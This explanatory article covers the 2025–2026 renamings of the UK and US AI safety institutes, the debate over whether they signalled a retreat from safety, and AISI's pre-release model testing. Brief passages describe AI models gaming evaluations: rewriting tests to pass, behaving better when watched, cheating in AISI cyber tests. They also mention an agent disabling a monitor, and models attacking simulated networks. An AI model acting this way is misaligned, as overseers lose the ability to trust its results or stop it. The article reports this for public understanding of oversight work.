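# What survived when the UK and US AI safety institutes were renamed

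## What was renamed, and what did the governments say had changed?

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and study how such models could cause serious harm. Both began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute". Each government dropped "safety" from the name in 2025, and the American body changed its name again in autumn 2026. Many people who worried about advanced AI took the 2025 names as proof that governments had given up on safety. Most of the evidence for or against that reading comes from what the institutes did afterwards, but ministers and officials also stated in the announcements what they wanted to add and what they were willing to drop.

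The British body is usually abbreviated to AISI, which fits both of its last two names. The American body has had three names in three years, so it is easier to call it the US centre.

### Two institutes, seven names

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sunak argued that the companies building AI should not be the only ones testing it.

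The American institute came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* dates its founding to November 2023. Biden's officials placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and voluntary technical standards. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the institute's original mission was to lead US efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models.

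Neither institute had legal power over AI developers when it was founded. The UK's AISI had no statutory basis and was not a regulator. In the US, leading companies agreed voluntarily under Biden to share details of their models with the new institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Each institute could ask for access to a model, but a company could legally refuse. The 2025 renamings neither added nor removed legal powers.

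| Body | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| US | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | In use by 12 October 2026 |

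### What the institutes test for

The best-known part of the work is pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model before release, while its developer can still add protections or hold it back. The US centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes AI evaluations as a way to assess and compare how models perform on different tasks. For example, a tester might give an unreleased model access to a deliberately weak computer network and record how far it gets towards breaking in.

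Those protections are called safeguards: the refusals a developer trains into a model, the filters that screen questions and answers, and the monitoring of accounts. If a model declines to give instructions for making a nerve agent, a safeguard has worked. Government testers often ask for a copy of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed, because they want to know whether it is able to help, which a refusal doesn't show.

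Misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI to do harm. For example, a fraudster might have a model write thousands of convincing messages that appear to come from a victim's bank. Governments worry most about a terrorist getting help with a pathogen. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users and that nobody can readily stop. An AI agent might, for instance, switch off a monitoring program that would have interrupted its task. Police work and border controls do little about a case like this because no criminal is involved.

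Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers and users intend. For example, a coding model that is rewarded in training whenever the tests pass may learn to rewrite the tests, when alignment researchers want it to fix the program. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A researcher might look for an internal pattern that appears whenever the model detects that it is being evaluated, since this could explain why it behaves better during evaluations than in ordinary use.

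### The British announcement, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to risks "with security implications" and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. It also quoted Kyle as saying, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change."

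Some changes accompanied that assurance. The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, on crimes that threaten British citizens. One of its subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, the government had said it would outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for this purpose.

The partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, is harder to date. It looks new in the press release, which says the institute "will" partner with the laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI. But ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) used the present tense, writing that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory on the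 dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI, meaning abilities that serve both peaceful research and weapons work. He also wrote that they would "continue" to work with partners across government. So at least part of what the department presented in Munich as a new direction was probably already under way.

The government said in its press release that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle wrote in his letter that the department would instead address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption across the economy. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he told members that the institute's new name better reflected the "priorities they have always focussed on".

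Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the body since its taskforce period, said in the February release that its focus had been on security from the start. That is too strong as a description of its founding remit. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it described risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The 2025 text excluded bias, which is a real cut on paper, though a launch announcement is weak evidence of how staff spent their time. The 2025 text also excluded freedom of speech, but the founding text included no programme on it. Misinformation was probably the nearest thing, so this exclusion seems to have changed little for AISI.

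At the other end of that 2023 range was the risk that matters more to people worried about advanced AI, which is that AI systems could escape their operators' control. The Munich press release doesn't mention this risk, and all its examples of harm are caused by people, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the government had dropped the subject. Kyle returned to it in his letter and statement of 24 February. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people misusing them. He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks and must not ignore them. In the statement to Parliament, he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Far fewer people read a ministerial letter than a press release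 from Munich, but the letter has the same minister's authority and is more explicit.

Kyle's letter also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one whose developer lets anybody download and run it. Kyle told Parliament that US companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise all models, whatever their country of origin.

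### The American announcement, June 2025

On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Trump administration planned to give the US institute a new name that kept the word "safety". One of the sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. The name announced five days later did not include "safety". If the report was accurate, the administration was still choosing the name days before the announcement, and was doing so separately from the duties.

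Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he argued combatively that censorship and regulation had hidden behind national security for too long, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had never had the power to impose any. His tone had been quite different at an awards ceremony a week earlier. He said there that companies would want a place to go to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduces those remarks.

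Below the quotation the department set out six tasks, many of which continued the institute's work. The centre would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluate models for national security risks, write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards and coordinate testing with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. It would stay inside NIST. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same". A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director, Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, summarised the change for the agency's advisory committee. He mentioned the centre's role as industry's main point of contact and its continued place in NIST, but not the attack on censorship.

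The new list is narrower than the old mission in one respect. The department wrote that the staff's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" presumably means that testers can show the danger in an experiment, not just argue for it. A model that writes working attack code easily meets that standard. Loss of control was a harder case in mid-2025, when much of the concern was about systems that did not yet exist. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the department did not forbid work on loss of control, but it did not tell the staff to pursue it either. Kyle had given that instruction in February, and this is the largest difference between the two governments' texts.

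The Commerce Department's founding announcement of November 2023 promised standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content so that people could tell a synthetic image from a photograph. The 2025 tasks omit authentication without comment. They use the word "security" throughout, and "safety" appears in the announcement only in the institute's former name.

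Most of what the department added concerned other countries. The centre was to assess the capabilities of "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It was also to search adversaries' systems for security weaknesses, malign foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get in or trigger behaviour the user didn't request. The announcement's preamble also mentions looking for vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so American models were not exempt, but the task that names covert, malicious behaviour applies only to foreign ones.

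The last of the six tasks, a strange one for a testing laboratory, was to represent American interests abroad. The centre would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work to secure US dominance of international AI standards. The old institute also had an international role, and in November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes. The new task shifted the purpose of that role from shared testing methods towards trade defence. It also made one body responsible for both finding faults in American models and protecting their makers from foreign rules.

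### "Super Intelligence", autumn 2026

The third American name probably has a simpler cause. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full. As far as the law permits, federal agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their public communications, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The stated reason is that the older term no longer captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities.

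The order defines "Super Intelligence" as anything the existing statute covers as artificial intelligence, which may well include spam filters. AI researchers normally use the word for a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The order's definition applies until the President or Congress adopts a new one, and the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose one.

By 30 September, a day after the order, NIST had put the new term at the head of its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it first published nine years earlier. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the US centre's new name on 12 October, and NIST used it on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comment on a draft document. The order does not mention the centre, and the centre's page gives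 neither a date nor a reason for the change. The renaming most likely happened in the thirteen days between the order and the CNA article. The new name was given some thought, since a plain swap of terms would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", whereas the chosen name has an acronym one letter longer than the old one.

The tasks barely changed. NIST lists the same six as in June 2025, almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI" and the agency's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". It kept the phrase "demonstrable risks", the voluntary agreements and the opposition to foreign regulation. Other agencies responded to the order similarly. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Defense Department's AI office took a new name on 13 November and promised that its existing programmes would continue uninterrupted.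 The Marine Corps told personnel in its guidance on the order that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stayed the same.

That autumn, CNA used the US centre's new name in a report about a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The published list of tasks gave no indication of this plan.

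## Why were the new names read as a retreat from safety?

The British government announced the AI Security Institute three days after an international AI summit ended in Paris, and the timing strongly influenced how people read the new name. The summit was the third in a series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. France, the host this time, called it the AI Action Summit, which had upset people before either institute changed its name. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, compared the change to renaming the 2015 climate conference the "Energy Action Summit" and inviting fossil fuel companies.

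### Vance's speech and the unsigned declaration

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, US Vice President Vance (2025) said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, promised an AI Action Plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His best-known sentence, printed in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters", as quoted in Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech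 supremacy*.

Sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found too little in it on national security and too little practical clarity on global governance, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to another peer. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal risked undercutting Britain's credibility on safe AI.

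The refusal to sign is weaker evidence of a retreat than it looks, because many of the people most worried about advanced AI also disliked the declaration. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* quotes Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" reached at Bletchley on the risks from smarter-than-human AI. Wildeford, a forecaster who takes those risks seriously, wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that he was glad neither country had signed and that he thought the British explanation was right. The American government gave no reasons. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had probably refused for opposite reasons, the British because the text was too weak and the Americans because they disliked efforts to regulate AI.

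Vance's speech is much better evidence, because he publicly stated his administration's priorities almost four months before it renamed its own institute.

### The case for pessimism

Reporters immediately connected the British renaming to the speech. Axios (2025) mentioned the new name alongside the Trump administration's move away from safety as a primary goal. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) said Britain was reshaping its strategy to align better with the US, but also reported that the institute would focus on AI's most extreme risks. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* joked that the government's plans for AI were "now unburdened by those pesky ethics".

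Fortune made the most specific claim. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute would stop watching societal risks and that it "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". He was right that the government had dropped bias. But he was inferring the change on loss of control from a press release that didn't mention it. He asked Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, about this but published before getting an answer. Kyle's statement to the UK Parliament ten days later went against Meyer's inference. Birtwistle's complaint in Meyer's article was better founded. He said the government risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute, and that any plan for dealing with them elsewhere was unclear.

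Another argument, made in Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day of the announcement, is based on what the words mean. Safety is about preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. A bridge that collapses under ordinary traffic is unsafe even if nobody has attacked it. Institute staff who take "security" literally will look for terrorists, fraudsters and hostile states, and may neglect an AI system that causes harm without any of them. The Center, a Washington advocacy group, conceded that a name change can be only a name change, but saw in this one a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

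Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. She took it as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier models in defence, where their weaknesses could endanger national security. For instance, an adversary might extract sensitive information from a model's training data. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks, but feared that officials working "under the banner of security" would examine the systems superficially and give them a "clean chit" (a clean bill of health) before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators who were insulated from partnerships with industry. Her worry could apply even if AISI did more testing than before, provided the testing was shallow or too lenient towards the companies.

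In the US, people feared for the institute's existence before they argued about its name. In February 2025, after reports of planned job cuts at NIST, the institute's parent agency, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned in Fortune (2025) that such cuts would "severely impact" the government's capacity to research AI safety. Axios later reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting body, and that the administration had left the institute out of the Paris summit.

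A month after the American renaming, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) made the fullest case against it in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They argued that "language is never neutral" and that the administration was moving from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. They saw security work as measurable but potentially narrow, whereas a commitment to safety includes addressing long-term risks and preventing new models from leading to catastrophe. As evidence, they cited Lutnick's attack on regulation and a March submission in which OpenAI asked the government to turn the institute into a single "front door" for companies. They also cited a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had just removed from a budget bill.

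Carvão and his co-authors had also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan. They counted 41% of Big Tech submissions as supporting acceleration, while nearly 94% of civil society respondents stressed public interest, responsible AI and safety. The comments are good evidence of what the commenters wanted, but like the rest of the article's evidence, they are about the politics around the centre and don't show what its staff were doing. Carvão had been milder a day after the announcement, when he wrote in his own newsletter that the centre kept some of its core objectives. He called parts of the change reassuring and asked whether security would be enough.

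The strongest pessimistic case combines all this. Two governments that had pioneered the testing of advanced AI removed "safety" from their institutes' names within four months, and both narrowed the published remit. Vance had mocked worry about safety in front of other governments in Paris, and the American institute had come close to deep cuts. A pessimist could add that researchers who care about loss of control may notice these signals and leave or not apply, and that a company that lets the government test its models voluntarily may conclude that nobody will mind if it stops. This reading persisted into November 2025, when Opinio Juris published *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, whose full title ends "and How its Policy Took a Sharp Turn".

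### Few pessimists relied on the names

Alignment researchers and forecasters wrote a good deal about the Paris summit, but few seem to have based their pessimism on the institutes' names. The bleakest account is *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi. He wrote that hopes of international coordination on existential risk were "utterly collapsing" and blamed the summit's hosts and, above all, Vance. Neither he nor Wildeford mentions the renaming.

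Both wrote in the week of the summit, when the new British name was at most a day or two old, so their silence about it shows little except that they had reached their conclusions without it. The same is true of the people Mowshowitz quotes. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, said the summit had missed an opportunity to take the risks seriously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had called after Bletchley for summits that moved towards binding commitments, said that "we've slammed the brakes". His mood changed at the prospect of a legal power. When a journalist reported that Kyle intended to regulate AI and force companies to give AISI their models for testing, Ó hÉigeartaigh joked that he took back every mean thing he had said about the UK.

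Wildeford was also less gloomy about the future than the others. He pointed out that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022, and he expected it to be quite different again in 2026.

Among groups focused on advanced AI, the Center for AI Policy most clearly treated the name itself as a warning. Some people who welcomed the political turn also saw the new name as a sign of change, but approved of it. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for moving the discussion beyond safety and cited Britain's new name as evidence that other countries were following. Critics and supporters thus agreed that the name signalled a move away from safety, though none of them had yet seen any work by the renamed institute.

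### The replies at the time

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, focused on the institutes' work rather than their names. After the British announcement, MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." In June, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted him describing the American change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson wanted lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority, so he may have had a tactical reason to describe it in terms that both parties could accept. Still, the centre's published tasks mostly support his description. The draft press release that Axios described in May also kept most of the old responsibilities, and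 FedScoop counted the centre among several Biden-era activities that had survived a change of rhetoric.

Other commentators thought the new British name described what the institute already did. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, was delighted that governments were paying less attention to existential risk, which he considered a distraction. But he saw little to change at either institute, since both had been working on weapons, cyber-attacks and other risks he thought real. Late in 2024 they had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, wrote that the rebranding "achieves little", since the institute had always focused mainly on extreme risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people adopt the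 technology.

A less contentious name may also protect the work. Brundage, in *reflections on VP Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit*, called security "the new safety" and thought it might have "more staying power", because safety had acquired a bad reputation in some circles. He mostly meant protecting chips and AI models from theft, rather than testing what models can do, but his political reasoning also applies to the institutes. A minister who wanted to keep an institute open in 2025 had good reason to leave "safety" out of its name.

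### Four claims in one inference

To get from a new name to a more dangerous world, a pessimist needs four claims:

1. A new name signals new priorities.
2. New priorities change the work.
3. Changed work leaves the government knowing less about the danger.
4. A government that knows less does less to restrain developers.

Governments sometimes choose a name to please an audience, and they can change their priorities without changing the name. ARI noted that Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, to call the American institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The word "safety" was therefore already at risk for reasons unrelated to Vance's speech. If MacCarthy is right about the British case, the institute's new name reflected priorities it already had.

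New priorities, in turn, don't automatically change an institute's work, because it still has its specialists, half-finished projects and agreements with companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher who helped start the British institute's Safety Case Team, which worked on structured arguments that a system is safe enough, explains why it later split into several teams. The researcher gives a technical reason, which is that existing risks need a different kind of oversight from risks that have yet to appear. This is an insider's account, and insiders tend to see their own reasoning more clearly than pressure from above. Staff can also carry on for a year before budgets and hiring reflect a minister's wishes, so early continuity offers little reassurance.

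Even a real change in the work might not reduce what a government knows. Testing whether a model can break into a network helps assess the risk that criminals could use it to do so, and also the risk that it might do so without instructions. Defence scientists may know things about weapons that AI researchers don't, and universities, charities and the companies themselves could take over some of what an institute drops. But testing how well a model attacks a network when told to does not show whether it would ever do so unasked, so a government could become expert in security testing and still learn almost nothing about that.

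The link from knowing a model's risks to restraining its release may be the weakest, since neither institute had the power to stop a release. A developer could read an alarming result and launch anyway, or hold a model back for commercial reasons unrelated to the tests. If the tests never restrained anybody, losing them would do less harm than the pessimists feared.

Each claim can be likely while the conclusion remains doubtful. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance. The pessimists can argue more directly for the same conclusion by saying that an administration hostile to precautionary regulation will restrain developers less, whatever it calls its testing centre. That argument starts from Vance's speech and doesn't depend on the names.

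### Six things to check

Much of the disagreement is about facts that an outsider can at least partly check. Six of them bear on whether the institutes retreated:

1. Remit. This is the easiest to check, because the governments published it, but it proves the least. An institute can neglect a task on its list or do useful work that the list omits.
2. Access to unreleased models. What matters is whether companies still hand models over before launch, how early they do it, and whether testers can work with the safeguards reduced. A voluntary agreement may remain in force on paper after a company has stopped sharing much.
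3. Work on loss of control. Evidence would include experiments, papers and grants devoted to it. A general cyber test counts only in part.
4. Money and staff. Carson named resources as the real challenge, and Axios called investment in NIST a key indicator of the administration's priorities. Departures matter as well as headcount, since a small institute can lose most of its expertise on a subject when a few people leave.
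5. Publication. An institute might test more models than ever and report less to the public. Outsiders would then struggle to tell careful scrutiny from the superficial kind that Khlaaf feared.
6. Influence on decisions. A developer might fix a safeguard, delay a launch or restrict access because of a government test, or a minister might change policy. This is the hardest to establish, because companies seldom explain what they would have done otherwise.

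## Did the British institute keep testing models before release?

AISI kept testing unreleased models after it was renamed in February 2025, and by late 2026 its hardest cyber test was far more difficult than any it had run under the old name. But the public record is incomplete, because for eleven months from December 2024 AISI published no post dedicated to the results of a named new model. In 2026, the American government also kept AISI from accessing some of the latest models for a time.

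### How a test runs

AISI needs the developer's consent to test a model, because it has no power to demand one. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both the British and American institutes. The developer gives AISI a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in its training, and may later release a different one to the public.

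To test whether a model's safeguards hold, AISI leaves them on and tries to get past them. AISI wrote in September 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied tools and non-public details of their safeguards for this work. To measure what a model can do, AISI needs the safeguards off. In an account of a cyber test from summer 2026, AISI explained that as a trusted partner it can switch off the developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour. It had also given the models in that test access to the open internet, since a human attacker would have it.

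Staff then connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results, and give it a set of tasks. For each task, the model can use a limited number of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per task in some cyber tests and 100 million in others. Recent models were still improving when they reached the higher limit, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped early.

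Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so AISI repeats each task, often five or ten times. Staff also need to check how a model succeeded. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that comes across a file containing the answer would pass the task without having broken into anything.

AISI tells the developer about weaknesses so that the developer can fix them. OpenAI described "rapid feedback loops" for this. The public sees less than the developer does. AISI publishes a blog post or technical report on some tests, and a developer can summarise others in its system card, the document it releases with a model.

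Testing, launch and publication can all happen within about three weeks. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and the results came out on 1 December. AISI did twelve runs, and a typical one took over 15 hours, so it probably ran several at once. The dates also mean that ministers had the results at most a few days before the launch.

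### What the companies have agreed to

The agreement with Google DeepMind shows how little these documents bind a company. In the science department's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, December 2025), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement is voluntary, not legally binding, and lasts 36 months. It doesn't say that access must come before launch, or how long before.

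The same memorandum covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, built around England's national curriculum. The department that runs AISI may therefore become a customer of Google, whose models AISI tests. The two sides wrote that taking part would neither help nor hurt Google in later contract competitions.

AISI signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind at the same time. AISI said in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* that the agreement built on their existing work testing frontier models. The first two research subjects were AI's effect on the economy and how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, described the work as foundational research on security and safety.

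Fortune (2025) asked Isaac, the company's director of responsibility, whether AISI could stay objective about a partner's models. He didn't answer directly, but said that the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI, that it looked at future questions rather than present models, and that no money changed hands. Neither research subject requires AISI to grade a Gemini model, which supports his account. There is still a case for the evaluators without industry partnerships that Khlaaf wants, because staff who write papers with a company may find it harder to embarrass it later.

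Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with AISI is about the science of testing. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how conversational systems treat users in sensitive situations. It contains no promise of access to unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British work in similar terms, along with a parallel agreement with the American centre.

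In 2026, AISI learned that a company's consent may not be enough to let it test a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that AISI had since resumed testing, including of Argon. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* said that AISI had "once again" received access to major American models before release. In Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only that the evaluations followed work with developers and the US government.

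It is unclear how long the US government's block lasted, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the pause that followed an incident in AISI's own cyber testing that summer. Still, the block threatened pre-release testing more seriously than anything in the British announcement of February 2025. Britain has no frontier developer of its own to fall back on if the US imposes another.

### The record before and after February 2025

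AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. Under its old name, it published two evaluations of named models, both of which it labelled "pre-deployment" and did jointly with the American institute. It has since published pre-deployment evaluations of at least three more models.

| Results published | Developer | Model tested before release | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Joint evaluation with the US institute |
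| December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | Joint evaluation with the US institute |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Alignment |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber |
| December 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber |

That works out at about one every seven months under each name, which is not evidence of a retreat or an expansion. The numbers are small, and they are a minimum. AISI also published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and probably obtained at least one of those models before release too, and its chart for a single cyber test compares nine models.

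AISI very likely kept testing models throughout 2025 but published less about it. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with AISI as continuing. The best evidence against this is the gap between AISI's o1 evaluation on 18 December 2024 and its post on three Claude models on 26 November 2025. In between, it wrote mostly about methods, such as a benchmark for whether models can copy themselves and ways to improve the statistics. Anybody who checked its blog in October 2025 could reasonably have suspected that the testing had mostly stopped.

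All five models in the table come from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI says it has worked with Google DeepMind on model testing, but none of its posts up to October 2026 is about a named Google model. So AISI tests more than it reports, and outsiders can't tell how much more.

The mix of subjects has also changed. Tests that AISI published in May 2024 covered cyber, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. Since then, most of its posts on particular models have been about cyber-attacks or models misbehaving. But its research is still broader than "security" suggests. It produced a method for measuring how far models help with fraud, which fits the new criminal misuse team, and it also studied how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters. The voter study appeared seven months after a press release that had seemed to drop misinformation as a subject.

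AISI has also followed Kyle's instruction to test open models. In July 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI doesn't need permission to test a model it can download, but by then the model is already public.

### "The Last Ones"

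AISI's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A real attack needs many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

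In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. AISI warned against reading much into this failure, because the model got stuck in the office systems and never reached the machinery.

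In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. If a later version of a model can do noticeably better, a pre-release test of an early checkpoint may understate the abilities of the model the developer eventually ships, in cyber-attacks and in other areas.

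These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody gave it a way in. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave another reason for doubt, reporting that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe.

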